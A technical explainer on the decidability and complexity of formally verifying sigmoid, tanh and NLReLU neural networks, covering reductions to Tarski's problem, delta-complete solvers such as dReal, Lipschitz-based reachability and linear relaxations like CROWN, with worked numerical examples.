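Isac and colleagues extended the translation to tanh and to NLReLU, which is the function ln(max(0, z) + 1). It is zero for negative z and grows like a logarithm for positive z. Its formula is

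either (z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and exp(y) = z + 1).

This translation shows that verification is no harder than Tarski's problem, but it could still be much easier. Linear programs are also statements in Tarski's theory of addition and multiplication, and fast algorithms solve them even though the full theory takes doubly exponential time. Showing that verification is as hard as Tarski's problem requires the reverse translation, from arbitrary statements with exp to questions about networks.

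### From formulas with exp to networks

Isac and colleagues build a logarithm by treating neurons' outputs as given and their inputs as the results. They then use the logarithm to multiply two variables and to compute exponentials. They need this construction because a network has no exponential neuron and no obvious way to multiply two variables, since its weights are fixed rational numbers.

A query asks whether suitable real numbers exist, so it can prescribe a neuron's output and leave its input free. If a sigmoid neuron has input a and the specification requires its output to be x, then a must be the inverse sigmoid of x. The inverses of sigmoid and tanh both contain logarithms. For x between 0 and 1,

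- sigmoid⁻¹(x) = ln(x) - ln(1 - x),
- tanh⁻¹(x) = ½ · ln(1 + x) - ½ · ln(1 - x),
- NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x).

Subtracting twice the second line from the first cancels ln(1 - x) and leaves ln(x) - ln(1 + x). Adding the third line cancels ln(1 + x) as well:

sigmoid⁻¹(x) - 2 · tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x).

At x = 0.5, the inverse sigmoid is 0, because the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. The inverse tanh is ½ · ln(3), or about 0.5493, and NLReLU(0.5) = ln(1.5), or about 0.4055. The left-hand side is therefore 0 - 1.0986 + 0.4055 = -0.6931, which is ln(0.5).

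For x ≥ 1, a single neuron is enough to compute ln(x), since NLReLU(x - 1) = ln(x). A specification may contain "or", so it can cover each range of x with the right formula. It can also express the exponential, because y = exp(x) means the same as x = ln(y).

Multiplication works as it does on a slide rule. If a, b and c are positive, then c = a · b exactly when

ln(a) + ln(b) = ln(c).

For 2 · 3 = 6, the logarithms are about 0.693, 1.099 and 1.792. Negative factors need a change of sign before and after, and a product with a zero factor is zero.

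At this point every statement with exp whose only quantifiers are "there is" has become a verification query. Tarski's problem also includes statements with "for every". By Wilkie's theorem these have equivalents that use only "there is", but Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm that finds them. They therefore replace exp by a bounded relative,

e(x) = exp(1/(1 + x²)),

whose values lie between 1 and 2.72. Macintyre and Wilkie had shown two things about this function. An algorithm can convert any formula with e(x) into an equivalent one that uses only "there is". And if the theory of the reals with e(x) is decidable, so is the theory with exp.

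All that remains is to express e(x) with the tools already built. The equation y = e(x) holds exactly when

ln(y) · (x · x + 1) = 1.

For example, if x = 1, then y = exp(½), the logarithm of y is ½, and ½ · 2 = 1. A sound and complete verifier for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU could therefore decide every statement about the reals with exp, which completes the equivalence.

Bollig gives a shorter proof that avoids e(x) by allowing "for every" in the specifications. Every formula with exp then translates directly into this richer specification language in polynomial time.

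### Is NLReLU necessary?

NLReLU is a rare activation, and few networks combine it with sigmoid and tanh. Isac and colleagues describe it as less mainstream than the others and say they plan to remove it, but Bollig's 2026 proof still uses it. The published equivalence therefore does not rule out that verification is decidable for networks with only sigmoid and tanh, even if the theory of the reals with exp is undecidable.

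Allowing both sigmoid and tanh in a network does not change whether verification is decidable, because tanh(x) = 2 · sigmoid(2x) - 1, so each function is a stretched and shifted copy of the other. In the identity for ln(x), sigmoid and tanh can cancel ln(1 - x), but ln(1 + x) remains until NLReLU removes it.

There does seem to be a way around NLReLU, which neither Isac and colleagues nor Bollig take. It builds multiplication from the addition formula

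tanh(a + b) = (tanh(a) + tanh(b)) / (1 + tanh(a) · tanh(b)).

Take three tanh neurons with inputs a, b and a + b, and let their outputs be s, t and r. If the specification requires t = ½, the formula becomes

r = (s + ½)/(1 + s/2) = 2 - 3/(s + 2),

and so 1/(s + 2) = (2 - r)/3. As a varies, s + 2 takes every value between 1 and 3. Linear conditions on three neurons can thus express that one number is the reciprocal of another, as long as the number lies in that range. For s = 0, the neuron gives r = ½, and (2 - ½)/3 is indeed ½.

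Reciprocals lead to squares, because

1/w - 1/(w + 1) = 1/(w² + w),

and taking the reciprocal once more gives w² + w. Squares lead to products, because 2pq = (p + q)² - p² - q². Multiplying by fixed rational numbers and adding constants extends this to factors in any bounded range. The exponential on a bounded range follows from exp(2a) = (1 + tanh(a))/(1 - tanh(a)).

These products cannot handle arbitrarily large numbers, as the logarithm built with NLReLU can, but large numbers can be avoided. Every real number x equals p/q for some p and q between -1 and 1, with q > 0 and p² + q² = 1. Substituting p/q for each x and multiplying out the denominators turns a polynomial condition on the x's into a polynomial condition on bounded numbers. The function e(x) becomes exp(q²), because 1/(1 + x²) equals q².

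Together with the two facts from Macintyre and Wilkie, this would make verifying networks with only tanh activations equivalent to Tarski's problem, provided that specifications may link inputs to outputs, as in the theorem of Isac and colleagues. The steps are elementary, but the published theorem is still for networks with NLReLU.

### Training and lower bounds

In *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*, Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023) prove an equivalence for training that does not need NLReLU. The training problem is to decide whether a network with a given layout has real weights and biases that bring its total error on a finite set of data points below a given threshold, under a given cost function. Each neuron has either activation f or no activation function. For every such f, training is equivalent to deciding the "there is" statements about the reals with f.

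For the sigmoid, these are the statements with exp, and an algorithm that decides them would answer Tarski's question. So it is also an open question whether an algorithm can always solve the training problem for sigmoid networks. Training is undecidable when the activation is sine.

Training does not need NLReLU because the weights are among its unknowns. A neuron multiplies each weight by an incoming value, so if both are unknown, the network already contains a product of two variables. With products, exp(z) is easy to recover from a sigmoid output y as y/(1 - y). In verification the weights are fixed, so the product has to be constructed another way.

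Hankala and colleagues also limit how badly an algorithm could fail. To state that a function P has a zero, it is enough to state that

there is a distance d such that, for every ε > 0, some point within d of the origin makes |P| smaller than ε.

If such points exist for every ε, some of them accumulate around a point of the bounded region, and P is zero there because it is continuous. For any particular d and ε, a program can search through rational points and will eventually find a suitable one if it exists. The difficulty comes from the two quantifiers in front, over d and ε. With them, the problem is at or below the third level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies undecidable problems by how many alternating quantifiers they need. The same bound holds for sine.

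Even if exact verification turns out to be decidable, it may be slow. Wurm (2023) proved in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* that for exp and various S-shaped activations, exact verification is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as any in NP and is widely thought to be harder. Bournez and colleagues list the exponential, the Gaussian exp(-x²) and the arctangent among the activations covered by Wurm's result, but they do not name the logistic sigmoid or tanh.

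### One hidden layer is decidable

Ivanov and colleagues removed the exponentials for networks with a single hidden layer. They proved that verification is decidable for such sigmoid networks if the weights are rational, each input ranges over an interval, and certain exponentials, discussed below, are rational numbers. The specification may be any first-order statement about the outputs that uses polynomials.

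The proof replaces each input xⱼ by tⱼ = exp(-xⱼ). Suppose a neuron has the weighted sum z = 2x₁ - 3x₂. Then

exp(-z) = exp(-2x₁) · exp(3x₂) = t₁²/t₂³,

and the neuron's output, 1/(1 + exp(-z)), is a fraction of polynomials in t₁ and t₂. If the weights are fractions, rescaling the inputs first turns them into whole numbers. Because exp(-x) falls steadily as x increases, an interval for xⱼ becomes an interval for tⱼ. No exponential of a variable is left, and Tarski's algorithm can take over.

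The network with two tanh neurons from earlier, y = tanh(2x) - tanh(x) with x between 0 and 1, shows the substitution at work. With u = exp(2x),

- tanh(x) = (u - 1)/(u + 1),
- tanh(2x) = (u² - 1)/(u² + 1),

and the difference simplifies to

y = 2u(u - 1) / ((u + 1)(u² + 1)).

The specification requires y ≤ 0.5, so a violation needs y > 0.5. Both factors of the denominator are positive, and multiplying by it gives

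u³ - 3u² + 5u + 1 < 0.

The left-hand side equals (u - 1)³ + 2(u - 1) + 4. Since x ≥ 0 means u ≥ 1, it is at least 4, so no violation exists. This proves the property for every x ≥ 0, including every x in the interval.

The same algebra gives the exact maximum. With t = tanh(x), the double-angle formula tanh(2x) = 2t/(1 + t²) turns the output into

y = t(1 - t²)/(1 + t²).

Its derivative is zero where t⁴ + 4t² - 1 = 0, and the only positive solution for t² is √5 - 2. This gives t ≈ 0.486 and x ≈ 0.531, inside the allowed interval. There (1 - t²)/(1 + t²) equals (√5 - 1)/2, so the maximum is

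y = √(√5 - 2) · (√5 - 1)/2 ≈ 0.3003.

The margin of the original specification is therefore about 0.1997.

A stricter specification shows why exactness can matter. If the limit were 0.3, the values at x = 0, 0.5 and 1 would all pass, since the largest of them is about 0.2995. A violation now requires

3u³ - 17u² + 23u + 3 < 0,

and at u = 2.89 the left-hand side is about -0.103. The corresponding input is x = ln(1.7), because 1.7² = 2.89, and the output there exceeds 0.3 by less than 0.0003.

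### The condition on the exponentials

The theorem of Ivanov and colleagues requires the exponentials of every bias and of the rescaled interval ends to be rational. These numbers become coefficients in the polynomial conditions, and Tarski's algorithm takes rational coefficients. By the Hermite–Lindemann theorem, the exponential of a nonzero rational number is never rational, so a network with rational biases can meet the requirement only if all its hidden biases are zero. The example network has no biases, but it fails the requirement because its interval ends at x = 1, where u = e² is irrational.

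Ivanov and colleagues call the condition mild because a tiny change to each parameter is enough to meet it. For example, a bias of 0.5 could become ln(1.6487), a change of about 0.00001. The proof then applies only to the altered network.

The condition can be avoided when the biases and interval ends are rational. If D is a common denominator of all the rational numbers whose exponentials occur, each of those exponentials is a power of E = exp(1/D). Treating E as a free variable and eliminating all the quantifiers leaves a list of comparisons between zero and polynomials in E with rational coefficients. By Hermite–Lindemann, E is transcendental, so such a polynomial is zero at E only if all its coefficients are zero. Otherwise, computing E to enough digits determines its sign.

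### What goes wrong with a second hidden layer

Suppose the example network gets another tanh neuron, which takes y as its input. Its output is

tanh(y) = (exp(2y) - 1)/(exp(2y) + 1),

where y is itself a fraction of polynomials in u. Giving exp(2y) a new name, v, does not remove the difficulty. The first layer ties y to u by a polynomial equation, so y has to stay in the query, and so does its relation to v. That relation is v = exp(2y), which no polynomial condition can express. In the first layer this did not happen, because x occurred only inside exponentials and in the limits of its interval. Once u had replaced it, x could disappear.

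Like depth, a specification can bring a number and its exponential together, even when the network has only one hidden layer. For example, "y is at most x/2" involves x itself as well as u. The theorem excludes such specifications by allowing only separate conditions on the inputs and the outputs.

If specifications could link inputs to outputs, verifying sigmoid networks with one hidden layer would be as hard as verifying those with any number of layers. The weighted sum of every neuron in a deep network can be made a separate input to a new network, which applies the sigmoid to each of them in a single layer. The specification then uses linear conditions to require each input to equal the weighted sum that the original network would have computed from the previous layer's outputs. Together, these conditions reproduce the deep network exactly. A claim that verification is decidable for shallow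 sigmoid networks must therefore state which specifications are allowed.

### Recurrent networks

Verification is provably undecidable for several kinds of network whose computation has no fixed length. A recurrent network, for example, reads a sequence of any length and combines each item with its hidden state, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step. Bollig considers recurrent networks with ReLU in the hidden layer and a single sigmoid output neuron. No algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some sequence of letters makes the final output at least ½. The same is true of "greater than ½" and "exactly ½".

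The proof uses probabilistic automata, which have finitely many states and move between them at random as they read letters, with probabilities that depend on the letter. One of Bollig's examples has two states, A and B. From either state, the letter α leads to A with probability 1/3 and to B with probability 2/3. The letter β swaps the two states.

A recurrent network can track these probabilities exactly. It has one neuron for each combination of a state and the letter just read, so four in the example. Every neuron has a bias of -1, and reading a letter adds 1 to that letter's neurons. After α, the two α neurons hold 1/3 and 2/3, and the two β neurons hold 0. If the next letter is β, the β neuron for A receives 2/3 + 1 - 1 = 2/3, and the β neuron for B receives 1/3. The α neurons receive 1/3 - 1 and 2/3 - 1, which are both negative, so ReLU sets them to 0.

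The output neuron subtracts a threshold from the probability of A and applies the sigmoid to the difference. With a threshold of ½, the word αβ gives sigmoid(1/6), or about 0.542. The output is at least ½ exactly when the probability of A is at least the threshold, so comparing the difference with zero would give the same result as using the sigmoid here.

It was already known that no algorithm can tell, for every probabilistic automaton, whether some word leads to acceptance with probability exactly ½. The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which Emil Post showed to be undecidable in 1946. Two tables assign a string of zeros and ones to each letter, and the question is whether some word yields the same long string from both tables. An automaton can store such a string as a binary fraction in its acceptance probability. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities for the two tables.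 A third automaton accepts with probability

½ · p₁ + ½ · (1 - p₂),

which is exactly ½ when p₁ = p₂, and only then. Since words can be arbitrarily long, no finite search can rule out a match.

Verification can also be undecidable for a feed-forward network in a feedback loop. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann consider a ReLU network that repeatedly sends commands to a physical system. They show that it is undecidable whether the system can ever reach a given set of states, even if the physical system is trivial and the network has a fixed depth and only three inputs and outputs. For the iterated networks of Bournez and colleagues, limiting the number of rounds makes the problem decidable. If the limit is written in binary, so that 20 digits are enough for a million rounds, the problem is NEXP-complete, and any algorithm for it needs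 exponential time in the worst case.

For networks that process graphs, the size of the input can play the role of time. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proves that verification is undecidable for graph networks with ReLU that can sum a value over all nodes of a directed graph. The proof marks some nodes and uses their number as the value of a whole-number variable. Because the graph can be arbitrarily large, the variable can take any value, and a verifier for such networks could solve Hilbert's tenth problem.

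## What can always be decided if a small error is allowed?

Approximate calculation settles most queries about sigmoid and tanh networks, whether or not exact verification is decidable. If each input ranges over a bounded interval, a program that evaluates the network at more and more points, and keeps track of its errors, will eventually prove the property or find a violation. The only exceptions are ties, which are queries where the worst output the network can reach exactly equals the limit.

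### Computing finely enough

The margin of a query is the distance between the worst output and the limit in the specification. In the example network, y = tanh(2x) - tanh(x) with x between 0 and 1, the worst output is the maximum found earlier, about 0.30028.

With a bound on the slope of y, evaluating y at one point limits its values on a whole interval around that point. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so the slope of tanh(2x) lies between 0 and 2, and the slope of -tanh(x) lies between -1 and 0. The slope of y is therefore at most 2 in absolute value.

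We can divide the input interval into cells of width h and evaluate y at the midpoint of each. Every point in a cell is within h/2 of the midpoint, so every output in the cell is within 2 · h/2 = h of the midpoint's output. With six cells, the largest midpoint output is about 0.2981, at x = 7/12. Adding h = 1/6 gives about 0.465, so y stays below 0.5 on the whole interval.

Cells no wider than the margin are always enough, because no midpoint has an output above the maximum. The number of cells therefore grows like 1 divided by the margin:

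| Limit on y | Margin | Cells that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1997 | 6 |
| 0.31 | 0.0097 | 103 |
| 0.3003 | 0.000017 | about 59,000 |
| the exact maximum | 0 | no number |

The program doesn't need to be given the margin in advance. It can start with a large h and keep halving it, computing each midpoint output with an error of at most h. If every computed output is below the limit by more than 2h, the property holds. If some computed output is above the limit by more than h, that midpoint is a counterexample. One of these tests succeeds by the time h is less than a third of the margin. At a tie, neither test succeeds, so the program runs forever.

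The same proof works for every sigmoid or tanh network with bounded inputs, because each has a computable bound on its slope. If each input to a layer changes by at most d, each weighted sum changes by at most d times the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the weight matrix. The activation multiplies this change by at most 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. Multiplying these factors over all layers gives a bound on the network's slope. In the example this bound is 2 · 2 = 4, twice the bound found above, so the program may need twice as many cells.

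We can reduce a specification with several inequalities to a single number by taking a maximum for each "or" and a minimum for each "and". For a classifier, this number is the largest output of any rival class minus the output of the correct class, and the limit is 0.

This doesn't settle Tarski's problem, even though verification is equivalent to it, because the formulas in that proof contain equations, such as the requirement that a neuron's output r be exactly ½. Written as an inequality, this requirement says that the distance between r and ½ is at most 0. A distance is never negative, so every solution is a tie.

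### The cost of more inputs

A grid with k cells along each of n inputs has kⁿ cells. With 103 cells per input, that is 10,609 cells for two inputs and about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ for five. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, even two cells per pixel give about 10²³⁶ cells. The grid shows that an algorithm exists, but it has too many cells to be usable for networks with many inputs.

### A tie with nothing to search

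Ties can also be a problem when the input is fixed. Feed the number 1 through two sigmoid neurons in a row, each with weight 1 and no bias. The output is

sigmoid(sigmoid(1)) = 0.6750375…

The number's decimal digits can show that it differs from a given fraction q, as the fifth does for q = 0.675. But if the number equals q exactly, its digits alone can never confirm this.

With a single neuron, the comparison always ends because sigmoid(1), which equals e/(e + 1), is irrational. If it were rational, e would be rational too, but e is irrational.

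For two neurons, Schanuel's conjecture gives the same result. Suppose sigmoid(s) = q. Then exp(s) = q/(1 - q), which is rational. The numbers 1 and s are linearly independent over the rationals, because s is irrational, so by the conjecture two of the four numbers

1, s, e, exp(s)

are algebraically independent. Those two cannot include 1 or exp(s), which are rational, so they must be s and e. But s · (e + 1) = e is a polynomial equation between s and e, a contradiction. If the conjecture is true, the output therefore never equals a fraction, and comparing digits always ends.

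The theorems from the earlier section do not prove this without the conjecture. The Hermite–Lindemann theorem applies to exp(α) only when α is algebraic, but s is transcendental. In the early 1970s, Dale Brownawell and Michel Waldschmidt independently proved a theorem that comes closer. It implies that at least one of exp(s) and exp(s²) is transcendental, but does not determine which.

### Answers that are correct up to δ

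Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, changed the question so that an algorithm can always answer it, even at a tie. The user chooses a small positive number δ. The algorithm then weakens the formula by letting each condition fail by up to δ, so that f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ, and y ≥ c becomes y ≥ c - δ. A δ-complete procedure always stops with one of two answers:

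- "unsatisfiable", which means that no values satisfy the original formula,
- "δ-satisfiable", which means that some values satisfy the weakened formula.

Sometimes both statements are true, and then either answer is correct. For example, take δ = 0.001 and the question of whether y = tanh(2x) - tanh(x) can reach a value c for some x between 0 and 1:

| c | Can y reach c? | Can y reach c - 0.001? | Permitted answers |
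|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | yes | yes | δ-satisfiable |
| 0.3005 | no | yes | either |
| 0.31 | no | no | unsatisfiable |

In verification, the formula describes a violation of the property, so "unsatisfiable" proves the property for any δ, while "δ-satisfiable" may be a false alarm. Running the network on the point the solver found can confirm that the violation is real. Similarly, when tools disagree in the annual competition for neural network verifiers, a claimed violation counts only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

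Asking about a value slightly above the limit can also prove a violation. Suppose the limit is 0.3, the network exceeds it by about 0.00028, and δ = 0.0001. If the question is whether y can reach 0.3002, the solver has to return "δ-satisfiable", because y can reach that value. This result guarantees that y reaches at least 0.3001 for some input, which violates the limit.

The total error that δ allows depends on how the user writes the formula. In the table, the network is a single expression. If each neuron has its own variable, as in the first section, the equations for h₁, h₂ and y may each be off by 0.001, and so may the final comparison. These errors can total 0.004, so for c = 0.303 the answer "δ-satisfiable" is allowed, although it was wrong for the single expression. In a deep network, later weights can magnify the errors of earlier neurons.

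### Why a δ-complete procedure exists

Gao and colleagues again use a grid argument. For one equation f = 0, they choose a grid so fine that f changes by less than δ/4 between any point and the nearest grid point. They compute f at every grid point with an error below δ/8 and check whether any computed value of |f| is below δ/2. If one is, the true value of |f| there is below 5δ/8, so the weakened formula has a solution. If none is, |f| is at least 3δ/8 at every grid point and therefore more than δ/8 everywhere, so the original equation has no solution.

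All this requires only that a program can compute f to any accuracy and that the variables are bounded, so it covers exp, sine and the solutions of many differential equations. For exp and sine, Gao and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete if the variables have fixed bounds and the formulas have limited nesting of functions. Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete. With differential equations the problem can be PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

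The problem is in NP because a grid point has a short description and is quick to check. The published hardness proof translates logic puzzles into formulas, but the translation contains a slip. It represents "true" by x < 0 and "false" by x > 1, but also requires x to be 0 or 1, which is contradictory. Using x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 instead fixes this. For δ below 0.5, no x satisfies both weakened conditions, so the tolerance cannot make x count as both true and false.

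### How dReal searches

The solver dReal implements this idea with interval constraint propagation, which discards whole regions at once instead of evaluating every point of a grid. It keeps a list of boxes that might contain a solution. For each box, it computes an interval that certainly contains all values of f on that box. If the interval excludes 0, the box contains no solution, so dReal discards it.

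Gao and colleagues give the example x - y² = 0, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y is at least 2, then y² is at least 4, and x - y² lies between -15 and -2, so it cannot be 0. The solver can discard the upper half of y's range. When it can't shrink a box further, it cuts the box in two. It returns "unsatisfiable" if no boxes remain, and "δ-satisfiable" if it reaches a sufficiently small box that it cannot discard.

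On the example network with the limit 0.5, five boxes are enough. Between a and b, the output is at most tanh(2b) - tanh(a), since tanh rises steadily. Repeated halving gives

- 0 to 0.25: at most 0.462,
- 0.25 to 0.375: at most 0.390,
- 0.375 to 0.5: at most 0.403,
- 0.5 to 0.75: at most 0.443,
- 0.75 to 1: at most 0.329.

Larger boxes fail. Between 0.5 and 1, for instance, the bound is 0.502, just above the limit.

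Gao and colleagues proved that the method is δ-complete if its pruning step meets three conditions: it never enlarges a box, never discards a solution, and never keeps a box whose computed interval excludes 0. If a formula contains "or", a logic solver chooses which alternatives to try, and interval propagation checks each choice. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal also produces proofs that other software can use to check its answers.

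### Stopping only on robust questions

Another approach keeps the exact question and lets the algorithm run forever on ties. Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski (2013), in *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers*, call a statement robust if its truth does not change when its functions change by a small enough amount. A class of statements is quasi-decidable if some algorithm never gives a wrong answer on it and always stops on robust statements. The halving procedure from the start of this section is such an algorithm, because a query with a single limit is robust exactly when its margin is not zero.

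Their theorem also covers some equations. The equation sin(x) = 0 has a solution between -1 and 1, and still has one after any small change, because sine goes from negative to positive there. But sin(x) = 1 is not robust on the interval from 1 to 2, because sine never exceeds 1 and a slightly larger right-hand side leaves no solution. The statement that the example network reaches exactly 0.2 is robust, since y is 0 at x = 0 and about 0.2995 at x = 0.5, so it crosses 0.2 in between. A δ-complete solver can show only that y comes within δ of 0.2.

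For several equations, Franek and colleagues replace the change of sign with the degree, a whole number from topology. A program can compute the degree, and if it isn't zero, the equations have a solution. This works if there are at least as many equations as variables. Encoding a network with one variable per neuron breaks this condition. The example has four variables (x, h₁, h₂ and y) but only three equations. Substituting the equations into the specification leaves a single inequality in x, which the theorem covers.

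Franek and colleagues showed that without the condition on the number of variables, no such algorithm exists for a large class of piecewise linear functions if the algorithm can only request approximate values and can't inspect the formulas. They did not know whether an algorithm that reads the formulas could do better.

### Reachability up to an error

A program can compute the whole range of outputs up to an error ε, rather than test a single limit. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) does this with a Lipschitz constant K, a bound on the size of the slope. Because the function can rise by at most K per unit of distance, each evaluated point gives an upper bound on the function everywhere else. Together these bounds form a sawtooth above the function. The algorithm always evaluates the function next at the highest tooth,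 and stops when that tooth is within ε of the highest output found so far.

In the example, with K = 2, the search starts at the two ends, where y is 0 and about 0.2024. The lines from the ends meet at x ≈ 0.551, at a height of about 1.101. The output there is about 0.29996, and the two new teeth have height 0.7006. Evaluating y beneath both teeth lowers the highest tooth to about 0.485. Five evaluations are therefore enough to prove that y stays below 0.5 and that its maximum lies between 0.29996 and 0.485.

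The guarantee holds only if K is large enough. To speed up the search, Ruan and colleagues also propose estimating K from the slopes between evaluated points, multiplied by a factor above 1. They argue that the estimate becomes large enough as the points fill the interval, but it can be too small at first. In the example, the slope between the two ends is 0.2024. With a factor of 1.5, the first tooth would peak at about 0.253, below the true maximum. A proof therefore needs a K computed from the weights.

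With several inputs, the algorithm nests the searches, so each evaluation for the first input requires a full search over the others. The running time therefore again grows exponentially with the number of inputs, though not with the number of neurons. On six ReLU networks with two inputs, the largest with 1,000 neurons, the tool DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average for ε = 0.01. On 14-by-14-pixel images, Ruan and colleagues let only eight pixels vary. For one image of a zero, they found that changing those pixels could not lower the network's confidence in the correct digit below about 74%.

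Ruan and colleagues state that reachability up to an error is NP-complete. To show membership in NP, they guess which inputs to change and in what order, and then search along one input at a time. This search can miss the maximum. For example, on the unit square, the function x₁ + x₂ - 10 · |x₁ - x₂| is 0 at (0, 0) and 2 at (1, 1), but changing a single input from (0, 0) only lowers it. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by guessing a grid point instead.

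The hardness proof turns a 3SAT puzzle into a ReLU network with inputs between -1 and 1. If the puzzle has no solution, the network's lowest output is 0. If it has one, some choice of 1 or -1 for each input gives an output of -1 or less. Computing the lowest output with an error below ½ therefore shows whether the puzzle has a solution, so the problem stays hard even with a fairly large tolerance.

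Isac and colleagues contrast this NP-completeness with the open status of exact verification. In their tolerant version, the question is whether the maximum is at least -ε instead of at least 0. Taken literally, this only moves the threshold, and the maximum can equal -ε exactly just as it could equal 0. The tolerance helps only if either answer counts as correct when the maximum lies between -ε and 0.

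### How large a network can dReal handle?

In published experiments, dReal verifies networks with tens of neurons, or a little over a hundred, and often takes minutes. Many of these networks represent Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is zero at the state where a physical system should come to rest and positive elsewhere, and it decreases as the system moves, which proves that the system settles there. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) recommends two hidden layers of up to 30 neurons each, or three of up to 10, because dReal can verify networks of these sizes effectively. In *LyZNet* (2024), dReal took between 442 and 3,375 seconds to verify each of three such functions on a four-core laptop.

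*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) compares dReal on tanh networks with its own method, which encloses the functions between straight lines. A control barrier function is negative in every unsafe state, and suitable control can always keep it from becoming negative. For two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds, while the paper's method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. On a third network of this size, and on one with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, dReal timed out, while the paper's method took 25 and 145 seconds.

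These queries are harder than checking a limit on a network's output, because they also involve the network's slope and the motion of the system. But these network sizes are consistent with what others have found. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses dReal only for a quadratic Lyapunov function. For the neural one, it uses α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on linear bounds that won the 2025 competition. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (November 2026) still describes solvers like dReal as scaling poorly to deep networks.

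### Do ties matter in practice?

An accidental tie is unlikely, because the weights of a trained network have many digits and the limit is usually a round number chosen without knowing the network's maximum. In the example, the maximum is irrational, so no rational limit can equal it.

One can also argue that ties do not need an exact answer. Gao and colleagues write that a system that becomes unsafe under a tiny perturbation can hardly count as safe. Franek and colleagues likewise point out that engineers design systems to tolerate small disturbances, but add that purely mathematical theorems are often not robust.

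But some natural specifications have ties built in. One is that the example network's output y is never negative. This is true, but the halving procedure never finishes because y is exactly 0 at x = 0. We can prove it using the slope, which is at least 0.92 between 0 and 0.1, so y rises from 0 there, and a grid can handle the rest of the interval. Asking whether two networks compute exactly the same function also creates a tie when they do, whereas asking whether their outputs differ by at most 0.01 leaves a margin in that case.

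Lyapunov functions have a tie at the resting state by definition. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) mentions functions that meet the condition there by construction, so it needs no numerical check at that point. *Hyperlyve* (2026), which works with ReLU networks, excludes a small box around the resting state from the query. This removes the tie, but small margins remain near the edge of the box. For example, a function that grows like the square of the distance from the resting state is only about 0.0001 at a distance of 0.01.

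Small margins are therefore a more common difficulty than exact ties. Vertovec and colleagues found that their method had to divide the space most finely where the barrier function or its safety condition was close to zero. Verifiers run with a time limit, and when one times out, the user cannot tell from that alone whether the margin was zero or just too small for the time available.

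## How are sigmoid and tanh enclosed between straight lines?

Verifiers for networks with thousands of neurons usually rely on linear relaxation, which encloses each sigmoid or tanh between two straight lines. Lines are easy to add and to substitute into one another, so a program can bound a whole network quickly. The resulting bounds are always correct in exact arithmetic, but they are wider than the network's true range of outputs. The verifier therefore sometimes returns "unknown" for a property that holds.

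### Interval arithmetic

The simplest bounding method computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, without using lines. To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, the program takes the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative weight. Sigmoid and tanh always increase, so applying them to the bounds on a neuron's input gives the bounds on its output. The program can bound every neuron in a single pass through the network.

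In the example network, y = tanh(2x) - tanh(x) with x between 0 and 1, tanh(2x) lies between 0 and 0.964 and tanh(x) lies between 0 and 0.762. Interval arithmetic therefore puts y between -0.762 and 0.964, although its true maximum is about 0.3003. The upper bound is too high because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the two neurons share an input, and y could reach 0.964 only if x were 1 in tanh(2x) and 0 in tanh(x).

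Verifiers still use intervals as a starting point because they are quick to compute. The version of α-CROWN (explained below) in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) begins with one interval per neuron and then tightens these intervals with lines.

### Chords and tangents

A line above or below an activation function only has to be correct on the interval from l to u that contains the neuron's weighted sum z. Sigmoid and tanh both curve upwards for z < 0 (they are convex there) and downwards for z > 0 (concave). A chord joins the two points of the curve at l and u, while a tangent touches the curve at one point. The method CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), chooses between them as follows:

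- If the interval lies on the concave side, the chord is below the curve and every tangent is above it.
- If it lies on the convex side, the chord is above the curve and every tangent is below it.
- If it contains zero in its interior, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches the curve to the right of zero. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve to the left of zero.

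When the interval contains zero, the program finds the touching point d by bisection. Take tanh between -1 and 2. For a trial value of d, the program compares the slope of the curve at d with the slope of the chord from the left end to d:

| d | Slope of the chord | Slope of the curve | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 | d is too large |
| 0.5 | 0.816 | 0.786 | d is too large |
| 0.25 | 0.805 | 0.940 | d is too small |

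Further halving gives d ≈ 0.458, where both slopes are about 0.816. Bisection never finds d exactly, so the program should use the tangent at a value slightly above d. That tangent passes just above the left end of the curve, so it is still a correct upper line. A tangent at a value slightly below d would cut below the curve.

If the touching point lies beyond the right end of the interval, the chord is the upper line. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) gives a test for the sigmoid, which also works for tanh: the chord is above the curve if the curve's slope at u is at least the chord's slope. For tanh between -1 and 0.3, these slopes are 0.915 and 0.810, so the chord is the upper line.

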